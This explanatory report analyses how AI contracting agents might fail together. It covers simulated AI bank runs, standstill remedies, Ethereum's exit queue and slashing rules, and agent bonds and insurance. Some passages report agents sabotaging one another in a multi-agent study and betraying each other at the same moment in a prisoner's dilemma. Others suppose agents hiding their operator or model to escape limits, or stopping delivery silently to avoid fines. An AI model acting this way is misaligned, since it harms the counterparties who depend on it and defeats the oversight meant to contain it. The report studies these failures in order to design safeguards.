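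Payment worked less well because the firm could promise so little. A promised payment counts as a debt, and the firm starts with only 1.46 more than it owes. Promising 0.10 to each of the fifteen depositors would make it insolvent before anybody withdrew. The firms used payments sparingly. Only 30% of agents committed in the first two rounds, compared with 57% under standstills and 60% under coalitions.

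Crowdfunding was the exception, with payment producing the most launches. The project needs fourteen of fifteen backers, so two holdouts can block it, and payment may be the easiest way to persuade them. But five of the seven extra launches came from Claude Sonnet 5. Projects also launched later with payment, in round 3.3 on average, compared with round 1.3 when backers formed a coalition.

Better information may explain some of the improvement under all three remedies. Agents received the firm's ordinary figures a round late, but they heard about offers and promises before making that round's decision. Fu and colleagues did not separate the effect of this fresher news from that of locking money in.

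### Runs that spread between banks

FRAIL has one firm per run, so it cannot show whether trouble spreads from one firm to another. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated three banks based on the American bank failures of 2023. (Rajan is Shreshth Rajan of Harvard College, not the Chicago economist.) Two of the banks represent Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, and the third is a safer regional bank. Each has 50 depositors run by GPT-4.1 mini, an older and weaker model than those in FRAIL. The depositors see their bank's finances and read one another's posts, and some have accounts at two banks.

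In the main run, Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits. First Republic followed after losing 40%, although it had started in better shape, and the regional bank lost 6% and survived. The withdrawal rate was 81% for uninsured depositors and 35% for insured ones.

Across a larger set of simulations, contagion had a tipping point that depended on how strongly bad news about Silicon Valley Bank affected First Republic's depositors. First Republic survived most simulations when this setting was below about 0.10 and failed in most when it was higher. Shared customers alone brought it down in 20% of simulations and the network of posts alone in 5%, but the two together did so in 65%. A coalition at the first bank might not protect the second if the same news reaches both.

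These results are weak evidence of how AI agents choose, because Rajan and Ruaño told the AI depositors in the prompt that they were more likely to withdraw if their neighbours were worried. They also scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline. When they replaced the AI depositors with a simple formula, the tipping point stayed about the same, which suggests that it comes from the links between the banks.

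Both experiments limited how fast money could leave, much as a breach throttle would, but runs still happened. FRAIL's bank could pay out at most a quarter of its initial deposits per round, and the banks in Rajan and Ruaño's simulation could pay out at most a tenth. In Rajan and Ruaño's model, regulators close Silicon Valley Bank once it has lost 25% of its deposits, which takes three rounds at the maximum withdrawal rate, or about twelve hours. Neither team varied the limit, so the results don't show how many more banks would have failed without it. The FRAIL results suggest that the delay could give a coalition the round or two it needs to form.

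### One agent for everyone

A standstill tries to make separate agents act together. A more drastic solution is to have one agent act for all the parties. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this with giving each person a separate agent, using simulated users who shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The single agent generally did better.

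The gap was widest for the computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could send messages and 7% if they could not. Many agents did nothing, especially in large groups. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Any standstill that depends on many agents signing early may therefore fail.

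Some messages also arrived too late to matter. In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context in only 47% to 67% of them. The researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the check. A contracting platform could copy the check by refusing a notice of termination until the agent has read any pending standstill offer.

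Firms probably wouldn't let one agent decide for both sides of a contract, but they may not need to. In the clinic runs, clear instructions about urgent bookings raised the success rate of separate Claude Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In the computing-budget runs, adding a leader that ranked jobs by value made teams of four and eight agents, but not teams of sixteen, perform better than the single agent. In a standstill, the firm in trouble or its largest creditor could act as the leader.

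### When nothing enforces the promise

FRAIL's software blocked every withdrawal that would have broken a promise, so the runs did not test whether agents would keep promises they were able to break. The prompt for the runs without a remedy describes a weaker promise, which a depositor could break, though the breach would be made public. Those runs gave depositors no way to make such a promise. Runs that allowed one would be a better guide to contracts, where a party can usually breach and face the consequences later.

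Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to settle a conflict without such software. Three agents running the same model were each told to convert the same program into a different language, and they began to sabotage one another. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Truces are possible without enforcement, but these agents were obstructing one another and had an obvious reason to stop.

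Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. If the agents that sign a standstill share a model, they might likewise all give notice in the same round, and a one-round notice period would then delay the run by only one round.

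### Groups that mix models

Using one model per simulation may have encouraged coalitions as well as bank runs, since agents that think alike can all join at once. Fu and colleagues did not test mixed groups. If deposits were equal and seven of the fifteen depositors never withdrew, as DeepSeek's agents might not, the other eight could all withdraw and the bank would stay solvent. But DeepSeek's agents were calm among other calm agents, and might have withdrawn too if they had seen eight others do so.

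*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides some indirect evidence, though it tested differences in information instead of differences in model. Groups of nine agents, all on a model called Sol, chose between a resource that could handle six jobs and one that could handle two. Each agent's prompt contained a number. When all nine agents saw the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent every job to the larger resource, and no group finished all eight jobs. When the researchers shuffled the same numbers so that each group received nine different ones, nine groups finished all eight jobs. Variety helped because the best result required the agents to split up. In a bank run, the best result is for everyone to stay, so variety would help mainly by making it less likely that everyone leaves.

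### Which contracts a standstill could protect

Unlike FRAIL's depositors, the thousand sellers in the earlier example have no reason to sign a standstill. A depositor wants to leave only if others might, so their promise to stay can persuade it to stay too. At a price of 130, a seller gains 10 by breaching whatever the other 999 do, so it also has good reason to break a standstill that nothing enforces.

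A standstill would be more useful one step later, among the creditors of firms whose sellers have breached their contracts. Suppose a wholesaler has 60 in cash and expects 140 in compensation from its sellers within three months. It owes 10 to each of twenty suppliers, who can all demand payment today. The wholesaler can pay everyone once the compensation arrives, but if seven suppliers demand payment now, it defaults. If fourteen agree to wait, the other six can collect at once and the wholesaler survives, just as FRAIL's bank survives once depositors have locked in 43% of the money.

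Software could enforce a standstill promise more easily than a promise to deliver goods. A supplier that agrees to wait only has to hold off on collecting payment, and a platform that handles the payments can block the claim. The supplier could still sue or cancel future orders outside the platform, so the agreement would have to cover those steps too.

The suppliers would also have to sign quickly, before seven of their agents had demanded payment. A clause in the original contract could instead commit each supplier to wait, say, a week if enough others do the same. Without such a clause, each supplier would rather be among the six that collect today than the fourteen that wait and risk never receiving the compensation. The wholesaler could treat the suppliers equally by paying each one 3 now and the rest later, but only a legal stay could make a supplier wait if it had signed nothing.

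## Ethereum staking: a queue for exits and a penalty that grows with joint failures

A stay or a standstill temporarily stops all exits. Ethereum, a blockchain, has two gentler devices for the computers that maintain it. A queue limits how much money can leave each day, and a fine grows when many participants break the rules in the same period. Software applies both automatically, so no regulator or board has to decide anything during a crisis. The comparison with contracts is loose because participants owe their duties to a network instead of a buyer, but the queue has been tested in practice, with billions of dollars waiting in it.

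### What validators do and what they can lose

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep without a central operator. On Ethereum, programs called validators do this work. Each validator's owner has deposited a stake of at least 32 ETH, the blockchain's currency (about $140,000 in September 2025). Every 12 seconds, the software picks one validator to propose a block of new transactions. Each validator also votes once per epoch, a period of 6.4 minutes, on which blocks belong in the record. Validators earn rewards for this work and pay small penalties for missed votes.

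According to Eth2 Book's *Slashing*, a validator is slashed for the more serious offence of contradicting itself, either by proposing two different blocks for the same 12-second slot or by casting two conflicting votes. An attacker could use such contradictions to get two versions of the record accepted and spend the same money twice. A validator that goes offline in a power cut pays the small penalties but keeps its stake.

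Many owners hand their ETH to a company that runs thousands of validators on the same systems. One mistake or decision at that company can therefore affect thousands of validators at once, much as one model's decision could affect a thousand contracting agents.

### How fast stake can leave

Owners who want their stake back have to join the exit queue. Without the queue, a validator could attack the network and escape punishment by withdrawing before anyone noticed (Neuder, Pai and Resnick, 2024, *Optimizing Exit Queues for Proof-of-Stake Blockchains*).

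The current specification, Ethereum's *Electra*, sets the limit for each epoch at a fixed fraction of all stake, but never more than 256 ETH. With 36 million ETH staked, as in October 2025, the fraction alone would allow about 549 ETH, so the cap applies. A day has 225 epochs, which gives

256 × 225 = 57,600 ETH per day, or 0.16% of all stake.

At that rate, a third of the stake would need about 208 days to leave. A third matters because two conflicting versions of the record can both become final only if validators holding at least that much stake break the rules. After a validator leaves the queue, its ETH stays locked for about another 27 hours, and the final payout can take several more days.

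### The long queue of 2025

The queue grew suddenly in July 2025 because of a popular trading strategy called looping. Lido, a staking service, gives its customers a token called stETH for the ETH they stake. Traders used stETH as collateral to borrow more ETH, staked that too, and repeated the process. Looping made money as long as staking paid more than the interest on the borrowed ETH.

According to The Defiant's *Ethereum validator exit queue hits record high*, addresses linked to the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun and the exchange HTX reportedly withdrew large amounts of ETH from Aave, a lending platform. Borrowing rates there rose from the usual 2–3% to over 10%. Galaxy's *Why ETH’s Unstaking Queue Has Suddenly Swelled* describes how, by 21 July, borrowing cost up to 2.25 percentage points more than staking earned, and traders rushed to undo their loops. Because these separate traders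 followed the same rule, the same rise in borrowing rates gave them all a reason to leave.

The queue grew from about 350,000 ETH to 744,000 by 26 July, and stETH fell to about 0.985 ETH, according to Galaxy's *Institutional Flows and Yield Strategies Drive Crypto Market Maturation*. The discount may then have lengthened the queue. An analyst quoted in The Block's *Ethereum validator exit queue climbs to over $3 billion in ETH* suggested that some traders were buying discounted stETH in August to redeem it for full value, which required joining the queue.

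The largest jump came from a single firm. On 9 September, Kiln (2025), which ran over 5% of the network, began to withdraw all its Ethereum validators because it suspected that someone had compromised its systems. It expected each exit to take between 10 and 42 days. This range is consistent with the size of the withdrawal, since 5% of 36 million ETH is 1.8 million ETH, which takes 31 days to exit, and the queue was presumably about ten days long already.

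By mid-September about 2.5 million ETH was waiting to exit. The wait passed 46 days on 14 September, compared with 18 days at the August peak, according to *The Protocol*, a CoinDesk newsletter. Some of the ETH came from Kiln validators that belonged to Lido, which expected to stake it again.

Ethereum kept running, and validators kept earning rewards while they queued. The delay mainly hurt owners who needed their money and had nothing to do with Kiln. Those with stETH could sell it at a discount, while others had to wait. Michael Marcantonio of the crypto firm Galaxy Digital called the queue "alarming" and noted that Solana, a rival blockchain, returns stakes in two days. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied that leaving is like a soldier quitting an army, which cannot hold together if any share of it can suddenly leave, as ForkLog (2025) reported.

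Ethereum's developers now plan to loosen the limit. *EIP-8061* (D'Amato and Elowsson, 2025) proposes removing the 256 ETH cap and doubling the fraction of stake that may leave. Kiln's *Glamsterdam* describes a simplified version, planned for Ethereum's next upgrade, that would allow about 1,187 ETH per epoch. At that rate, the September queue would have cleared in a little over nine days. As of late November 2026, the upgrade had no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026), so the 256 ETH cap still applies.

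### A fine that depends on other people's failures

Slashing costs a validator money in two main steps. It first loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or about 0.008 ETH on a stake of 32. About 18 days later comes the correlation penalty, which depends on how much other stake lost out to slashing during the 18 days before and the 18 days after the validator's own offence. If *B* is the validator's balance, *S* all the stake slashed in that window and *T* all the stake on the network, then

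correlation penalty = *B* × min(1, 3*S*/*T*).

| Share of all stake slashed in the window | Penalty on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| 0.0035% (39 validators with 32 ETH each) | 0.003 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

The penalty therefore ranges from almost nothing for an isolated mistake to the entire stake for an attack large enough to rewrite the record. The network destroys the forfeited money, except for a small reward to whoever reports the offence.

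Splitting a stake among many validators doesn't reduce the penalty. Suppose one operator has *K* ETH, all its validators fail together and nobody else fails. Its total penalty is 3*K*²/*T*, up to a maximum of *K*, whether it runs one validator or a thousand. Below that maximum, an operator with twice the stake pays four times as much. The only way to reduce the penalty is to make the validators fail at different times, which the rule is meant to encourage.

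The present rules date from an upgrade in 2025. Before it, the first penalty for a 32 ETH validator was 1 ETH, and the software rounded the correlation penalty down to a whole number of ETH. Even if 1% of all stake had failed together, the correlation penalty of 0.96 ETH would have been rounded down to zero.

### What joint failures have cost so far

Rated's *Slashings* counts 573 slashed validators in 151 separate events. The larger ones involved many validators under one operator.

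In February 2021, 75 validators run by the company Staked lost about 18 ETH in total because of a technical fault (The Block, *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug*, 2021). In November 2023, nearly 100 new validators at Bitcoin Suisse broke the rules within about two hours, according to DL News. That cost the company almost $200,000.

Lido's *Post Mortem* (2023) describes a smaller case in more detail. In October 2023 the operator Launchnodes lost contact with a data centre and switched its validators to a backup. It had not properly shut down the originals, so for a few minutes two copies of the same validators were voting. Twenty of them lost 1 ETH each. Missed rewards and the cost of shutting down about 2,500 other validators as a precaution brought the total to nearly 29 ETH, which Launchnodes promised to repay to Lido's customers. Lido expected no correlation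 penalty, because that would have required thousands more validators to fail in the same period.

Ankr made a similar mistake in September 2025, when it accidentally ran a second copy of 39 validators during maintenance. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) traces the events minute by minute. For a validator with 32 ETH, the correlation penalty would have been about 0.003 ETH, or $14. Missing votes while locked out for the next 36 days would have cost it over ten times as much.

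The Eth2 Book found that the correlation penalty had always been zero under the old rules, so it has had little chance to deter anyone. The book also traced nearly every slashing to an operator running the same validator in two places, perhaps in a misguided attempt to stay online. Using a wider mix of software would not have prevented those mistakes.

### Whether operators have diversified

There is little evidence that the penalty has changed which software operators use. Kiln advertised that it ran several kinds of validator software on several cloud services, but a firm might do that anyway to stay online. Buterin doubts that a penalty for rare disasters is enough to spread stake more widely. In *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, he proposed that penalties for missed votes, which happen every day, should also grow when validators fail together.

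He first checked whether validators with the same operator miss votes together. In one test, he counted 14.9 million pairs of joint misses, compared with 8.4 million when he replaced each validator with one from elsewhere that had a similar failure rate. Shared machines and internet connections are a likely cause. He then simulated a penalty that rises up to fourfold when unusually many validators miss the same vote. When he counted late votes as missed, the new rule reduced the gap between small and large operators' penalties from 17% to 10%, with small operators still penalized more.

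Other participants in the discussion doubted that this would do much for diversity. One pointed out that once a company has automated its setup, it can copy it to new machines cheaply and so look more spread out without changing much else. Another noted that a bug in popular software hits people who stake at home at least as hard as companies, which can pay staff to switch programs at any hour. Buterin left the effect on software choice as a question for further research.

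### A daily limit on breaches

The exit queue works much like the breach throttle in the earlier example, which allowed 50 breaches a day and so spread a thousand of them over 20 days.

Such a delay prevents defaults when help is available but limited. Suppose 300 of the thousand buyers each have between 10 and 30 in cash, so that a short loan would save them, and lenders can check and fund 20 firms a day. If every seller breaches on the same day, 280 of those buyers default. At 50 breaches a day, about 15 buyers need a loan each day and all of them get one. The highest safe limit is

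loans available per day ÷ share of buyers who need one = 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 66 breaches a day.

Neuder and colleagues criticise fixed limits like this on Ethereum. The network's security depends on how much stake leaves over several weeks, so they would let more validators leave on a busy day if few had left recently. In January 2024, a bankruptcy led 16,000 of about 900,000 validators to exit, and they had to wait up to five and a half days, though the network could safely have released them all at once. A contracting platform should not carry over unused places in this way, because lenders who funded nobody last week still can't check 300 firms today. Carrying places over would permit the sudden wave that the limit is meant to prevent.

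If the goods are due in ten days, only 500 sellers can leave before then, and the rest must deliver or breach by doing nothing. Ethereum avoids this problem because the network already holds the stake.

### Who gets the early places

Ethereum processes exit requests in order of arrival. This rule would favor the agent with the fastest connection when several AI agents react to the same price within the same second. A platform could instead collect all the exit notices from each hour and draw lots to set their order.

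Neuder and colleagues show that first come, first served works well if everyone is equally keen to leave. Otherwise, it is better to let those in a hurry pay to go first, and to keep a few places free for urgent cases that may arrive later. They knew of no blockchain that did this. Payment could work less well for contracts, because a seller close to bankruptcy may be the least able to pay. The calculation also leaves out the buyers. A platform could let sellers leave first if their buyers have already found another supplier, which would give every seller a reason to help its buyer look for one.

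Agents may also queue as a precaution. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the price will reach 130 on the day before delivery, when leaving would save a seller 10 but only 50 of the thousand can get out. If a seller can reserve a place in advance at no cost and decide later whether to use it, the place is worth

0.2 × (10 − 0.05 × 10) = 1.9.

Every agent would therefore reserve a place in the queue as soon as it signed a contract, and nobody could tell from the queue's length who wanted to leave. A non-refundable fee of 2 would remove this incentive, and a seller that wanted to leave at 130 would still gain 8. Ethereum partly avoids the problem because nobody can cancel an exit request, although validators earn rewards while they wait, so joining early costs them little. Neither method stops a pre-emptive run once sellers have decided to leave.

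### Getting round the limit

If a platform allowed each agent 50 breaches a day, a firm with a thousand contracts could divide them among 20 agents and break them all on the first day. Ethereum avoids this problem by limiting the total ETH that can leave, no matter how many validators it comes from. A platform could likewise limit the total value of the contracts that end each day.

Kiln's exit showed that under a shared limit, one large operator can fill the queue for weeks and delay everyone behind it. A hostile firm might do this deliberately. Separate limits for each operator or model would protect the others, but would also give agents a reason to hide who runs them or which model they use. A participant in Buterin's discussion suggested lower correlation penalties for validators that openly declare a common operator, and higher ones for those that don't. On a contracting platform, agents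 that disclosed and proved their operator and model could have their own limit, while all the rest shared a small one.

People will also look for ways around an exit queue. Ethereum has a separate queue for merging validators, and D'Amato and Elowsson note that a flaw in its rules lets owners use it to withdraw. Sigma Prime, a team that writes validator software, objects to its use as a priority exit in *Glamsterdam EIP Preferences*. A seller that cannot end a contract might similarly demand a new price, or transfer the contract to a shell company that then fails to deliver. A throttle would have to count these demands and transfers too.

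### Fining agents more when others breach

The correlation penalty could make the thousand sellers behave less alike. Suppose each has posted a stake of 30. A seller that breaches pays the expected damages plus a fine of 30 × min(1, 3*s*) from its stake, where *s* is the share of sellers that breach in the same month. At a price of 130, a seller gains 10 from breaching, before the fine. If 1% of sellers breach, the fine is only 0.90, so breaching pays. If everyone breaches, each seller loses its whole stake and ends up 20 worse off than if it had delivered. The fine equals the gain when about 111 sellers breach.

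A fine that grows with joint breaches reverses the incentive in a run, because each breach gives the other sellers less reason to breach. It also removes the advantage of going first, because the fine depends on later breaches as well as earlier ones.

Copies of one model may not split into 111 that breach and 889 that deliver. All thousand will breach and lose their stakes if each expects the others to deliver, but all will deliver if each takes into account that the others will decide as it does. Each copy could also breach with a probability of 11%, much as the software in Fu and colleagues' bank runs drew each agent's action at random. Nobody has tested which of these would happen.

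The fine should also be based on breaches as a share of contracts for the same good, which would keep it large enough to matter. If the platform hosts a million contracts and the share is measured across all of them, a thousand breaches make up only 0.1% and the fine is 0.09, as trivial as Ankr's.

One reason to fine a seller more when strangers also breach, even though this may seem unfair, is that its own breach then does more harm. In the example with the lenders, an isolated breach costs a buyer some money, but the same breach among a thousand others may ruin a buyer that cannot get a loan. The fine would also give firms a reason to avoid the most popular model, provided the platform published how many agents used each one.

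The defence fails when a firm had no choice. If a flood closes a port, every seller there misses its deliveries and pays the maximum fine. A critic of Buterin's proposal made a similar point about validators in Latin America and Africa, where poor connections could make many of them miss votes together. Worse, a buyer that defaults because its own seller breached would face the largest fine when it was shortest of cash, which could extend the cascade.

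Ethereum can use such a harsh rule because a validator that runs properly never signs two conflicting messages, and the signatures prove the offence. A missed delivery is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing. A platform could limit the extra fine to sellers that send a notice of termination while they hold the goods or the money to buy them, but an agent that knew this would stop delivering without sending a notice. The platform would then need a person to find out why the goods never came.

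## Bonds, escrow and insurance for AI agents

A bond for AI contracting agents needs rules on who puts up the money and who receives it. It also needs someone to judge whether a breach took place, because a broken contract rarely leaves proof as clear as a validator's two conflicting signatures. Researchers have proposed at least six schemes since late 2025. Few have gone beyond simulations and small trials, and most work best when agents fail one at a time.

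### Holding the buyer's payment

The simplest schemes use escrow, in which a neutral party holds the buyer's money until the seller has done the work. In ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from early 2026, a program on the blockchain holds the money. The buyer deposits the payment and names an evaluator, which can be a person, an AI agent or another program. If the evaluator accepts the work the seller submits, the program pays the seller. If the evaluator rejects it or the job expires, the buyer gets a refund.

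*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) replaces most of the evaluator's judgement with mathematical proofs. The seller's agent works inside a sealed system called the Airlock, which carries out each action only after checking the agent's proof that the action obeys the agreed rules. In the paper's example, a family puts €300 in escrow and hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip for up to €2,000. The agent cannot book a hotel rated below 7 or send a passport to anyone but the consulate. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

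The Airlock can stop an agent from doing something forbidden, but it cannot make the agent do what it promised. An agent that does nothing breaks no rule, and the contract ends in a refund. A refund would not deter the thousand sellers in the earlier example, who had each promised a unit at 100. Suppose every buyer had paid its 100 into escrow and the market price is now 130. A seller that fails to deliver gives up the 100 but keeps a unit worth 130, so it has the same reason to breach as before. Escrow returns the buyer's 100 but does not cover the extra 30 the buyer must now pay for a replacement.

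Escrow can even worsen the buyer's cash problem. A buyer with 100 in escrow and 30 in cash can afford a replacement at 130 if the escrow refunds it immediately. If the 100 stays locked until the contract expires, the buyer can't pay for the replacement and defaults on its own customer. The escrow should therefore release the buyer's money as soon as the seller gives notice that it won't deliver.

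### Deposits, underwriters and claims

Somebody other than the buyer has to put up money to cover losses larger than the price of the job. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which uses escrow when the user risks only a fee and adds an underwriter when the agent must handle the user's money. The underwriter sets a premium for the user and may require collateral from the company that provides the agent.

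In one example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The provider's $2 fee goes into escrow, the user pays a $0.20 premium, and the provider posts $1 as collateral. Afterwards, an evaluator compares the bank's receipt with the signed agreement. If the job failed for a reason the policy covers, the user gets the fee back, the provider can lose its collateral, and the underwriter repays the user's loss up to an agreed limit. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can still go ahead without cover.

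*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes that an insurer post the whole stake. The agent pays a premium, gives the insurer access to its private logs and may post a smaller deposit of its own. A user who suffers a loss files a claim with a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can raise the bond. The insurer must then match it, and an outside verifier decides the claim. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

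This arrangement helps agents without capital but weakens the deterrent, because the insurer loses the stake when the agent misbehaves. In Hu and Chen's model, the agent's own deposit and the value of its future business must together exceed what it gains by cheating. At a price of 130, each of the thousand sellers would need more than 10 of its own at risk, however large the insurer's stake.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes insurance that settles claims using a log of the agent's actions. The agent's provider registers precise promises, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list, and deposits a reserve. Software logs each action and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log, so that later changes can be detected. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has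 three days to hand over the log, and an independent verifier runs a fixed test on it. If the log is missing or altered, the user wins automatically.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) covers damage that an agent's operator can at least partly repair, such as an overly broad deletion from a database. The operator first tries to restore the data. A formula fixed in advance then sets a capped payout for the remaining damage. If the evidence is clear and nobody challenges the claim within a set time, a smart contract pays it from the operator's bond. Unclear cases that the agreement covers go to arbitrators.

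| Scheme | Who posts money | Who judges | Who gets the money after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | Buyer | The evaluator named in the job | Buyer, as a refund |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | Buyer | A program that checks proofs | Buyer, as a refund |
| Agentic Risk Standard | Buyer and underwriter, and often the provider | An evaluator | User, up to a limit |
| Insured Agents | Insurer, and sometimes the agent | The insurer, then a verifier | User |
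| Verifiable Agent Insurance | Provider, plus a bond from the claimant | An independent verifier | Claimants, in order of filing |
| Bonded Recourse | Operator or a third party | A formula, or arbitrators | Affected customer, up to a cap |

### Tests and actual use

Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which each provider had its own chance of failing, 15% on average. When the underwriter charged only its expected losses, users' average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended 1,412 in debt. A 60% surcharge left it with a balance of 9,431, the highest of any surcharge tried. Doubling the premium cut the share of users who bought cover from 45% to 13%, and the reduction in losses shrank to 24%.

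When the underwriter failed to recognise any of the risk, cover was cheap and 82% of users bought it, but the underwriter ended 67,483 in debt. All the failures in the simulation were independent, so it did not test a shock that hits many jobs at once. But the average job involved about 112, so the balance of 9,431 could repay about 84 jobs before counting any collateral, and a fault in a popular model could easily affect more than that at once.

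In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated database, the bond roughly halved the damage that nobody paid for, compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow account run by one company did equally well with the same payout rules. The blockchain's advantage is that the company holding the money cannot refuse to pay. The scheme also needs people to check claims, because losses were about five times as high when nobody challenged inflated ones.

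Violations were hard to detect. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested their verifier on recorded runs from three benchmarks, and it caught 63.6% of the runs that contained a violation. This rose to 79.8% when the software also recorded details such as what the user had approved. With these fuller records, the verifier wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean runs. It did worst on simulated customer service, where it caught under 20% of violating runs with the original records and about 60% with the fuller ones.

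These errors weaken a bond. If a seller forfeits a bond of 15 after 79.8% of breaches but also after 7.4% of proper deliveries, breaching adds only 15 × (0.798 − 0.074), or about 10.9, to its expected loss. Delivery of a standard good should be easier to verify than most of the rules in these benchmarks, but performance of a service contract may not be.

Bonds, escrow and insurance for AI agents have seen little actual use. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues ran 16 test claims with real money on the Base blockchain, and recording a session cost less than a cent. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a test network. Hu and Chen reported no tests. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Agentverse, a platform that lists AI agents, as having payments and star ratings but no insurance or way to enforce service guarantees.

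### A bond for the thousand sellers

In the earlier example, a seller that breaches expects to pay two thirds of the buyer's loss, so at a market price of *S* it gains (*S* − 100)/3. Suppose it also forfeits a bond *b* on top of those damages. Then it breaches only if

(*S* − 100)/3 > *b*, or *S* > 100 + 3*b*.

A bond of 15 raises the price above which sellers breach to 145. Once the price passes 145, all thousand sellers still breach, because they have the same bond and make the same calculation.

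Different bonds would spread out the sellers' breaking points. If the bonds are spaced evenly from 5 to 25, the breaking points run from 115 to 175. The average bond is still 15, so the platform holds the same amount of money.

| Market price | Breaches if every bond is 15 | Breaches if bonds run from 5 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0 | 0 |
| 130 | 0 | 250 |
| 144 | 0 | 483 |
| 146 | 1,000 | 517 |
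| 160 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 175 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The varied bonds are better than the uniform bond only when the price is above 145, though they also give a warning. At a price of 130, the uniform bond prevents all 250 breaches that would occur under the varied bonds. If the price rises by 1 a day, about 17 more sellers with varied bonds breach each day, and lenders that can fund 20 firms a day could keep up. But if the price jumps from 110 to 150 overnight, 583 of these sellers breach at once. A penalty that grows with the number of breaches, like Ethereum's, would discourage simultaneous breaches more directly.

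A platform would also have to decide who gets which bond. It could let buyers choose and pay a higher price for more protection. Buyers with little cash would then tend to choose large bonds, so the first breaches would fall on buyers better able to afford the losses. This approach would fail if the buyers' agents also ran on one model and all chose the same bond.

Paying the forfeited bond straight to the buyer does not always prevent default. At a price of 146, a buyer needs an extra 46 for a replacement and gets 15 from the bond immediately, so it must find another 31. The 300 buyers with less than 30 in cash therefore default, just as they did at 130 without a bond. The bond and expected damages total 45.7, so these buyers would have recovered almost their whole loss over time.

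### A fund that can pay fifty claims

Sellers could instead share the risk by paying into a common fund. Suppose the fund can cover 50 of the thousand contracts, and each contract has a 2% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 20 contracts fail, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the fund is ample. If instead there is a 2% chance that all thousand fail together and otherwise none do, the average is still 20, but the fund can cover only 50 of the thousand when they fail.

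| | Independent failures | All fail together or none do |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that the fund runs out | About 3 in a billion | 2% |
| Claims left unpaid if it does | Usually one or two | 950 |

The fund's record might not reveal the danger. If the contracts last a month and the sellers renew them each time, the fund has a 78% chance of going a whole year without a claim. After such a year, it would look better run than a fund that paid 20 claims every month.

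Designers of agent insurance have tended to start from average claims. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a pool funded by a small share of every payment for work and half of all forfeited stakes. With what the paper calls toy values, the pool grows faster than expected claims. But Bindschaedler and colleagues tested simultaneous failures, and found that a bond of ten times the maximum payout covered eight but fell short at sixteen. They suggest that failures across a whole workload would need outside money or rules for sharing what is left.

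Those rules matter because the order of payment affects how many buyers survive. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' reserve pays claims in the order users file them, which again favours the fastest agents. Suppose the thousand sellers breach at a price of 130 and the fund holds 1,500, enough to pay 50 buyers 30 each. The 300 buyers at risk have cash holdings spread evenly between 0 and 30.

If the fund pays the first 50 claims, and they come from a random sample of buyers, it saves about 15 who would otherwise have defaulted. Giving all thousand buyers 1.5 each also saves about 15, those short by less than that. But if the fund gives each buyer at risk only what it lacks, starting with the smallest gaps, it can save about 173. The fund would need to verify how much cash each buyer had, since every buyer would have a reason to understate it.

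Using several models also reduces the size of the fund needed. Suppose ten models each run a hundred of the contracts, and each model has its own 2% chance of failing. If the models fail independently, a fund that can pay 200 claims runs out less than 0.1% of the time, whereas sellers on a single model would need a fund that can pay all thousand claims. However, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even when firms use different providers.

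### How insurers propose to cover joint losses

Ordinary insurers face the same problem on a larger scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that dependence on a few model providers could cause correlated losses. It also argues that agents' abilities are growing faster than their reliability, which makes incidents more severe.

*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) describes a study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies that neither mention nor exclude them. Insurers may therefore owe money for risks they never priced. The study includes a scenario, not a forecast, with about $100 billion in direct losses. The company certifies and insures AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, though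 researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-authored the study.

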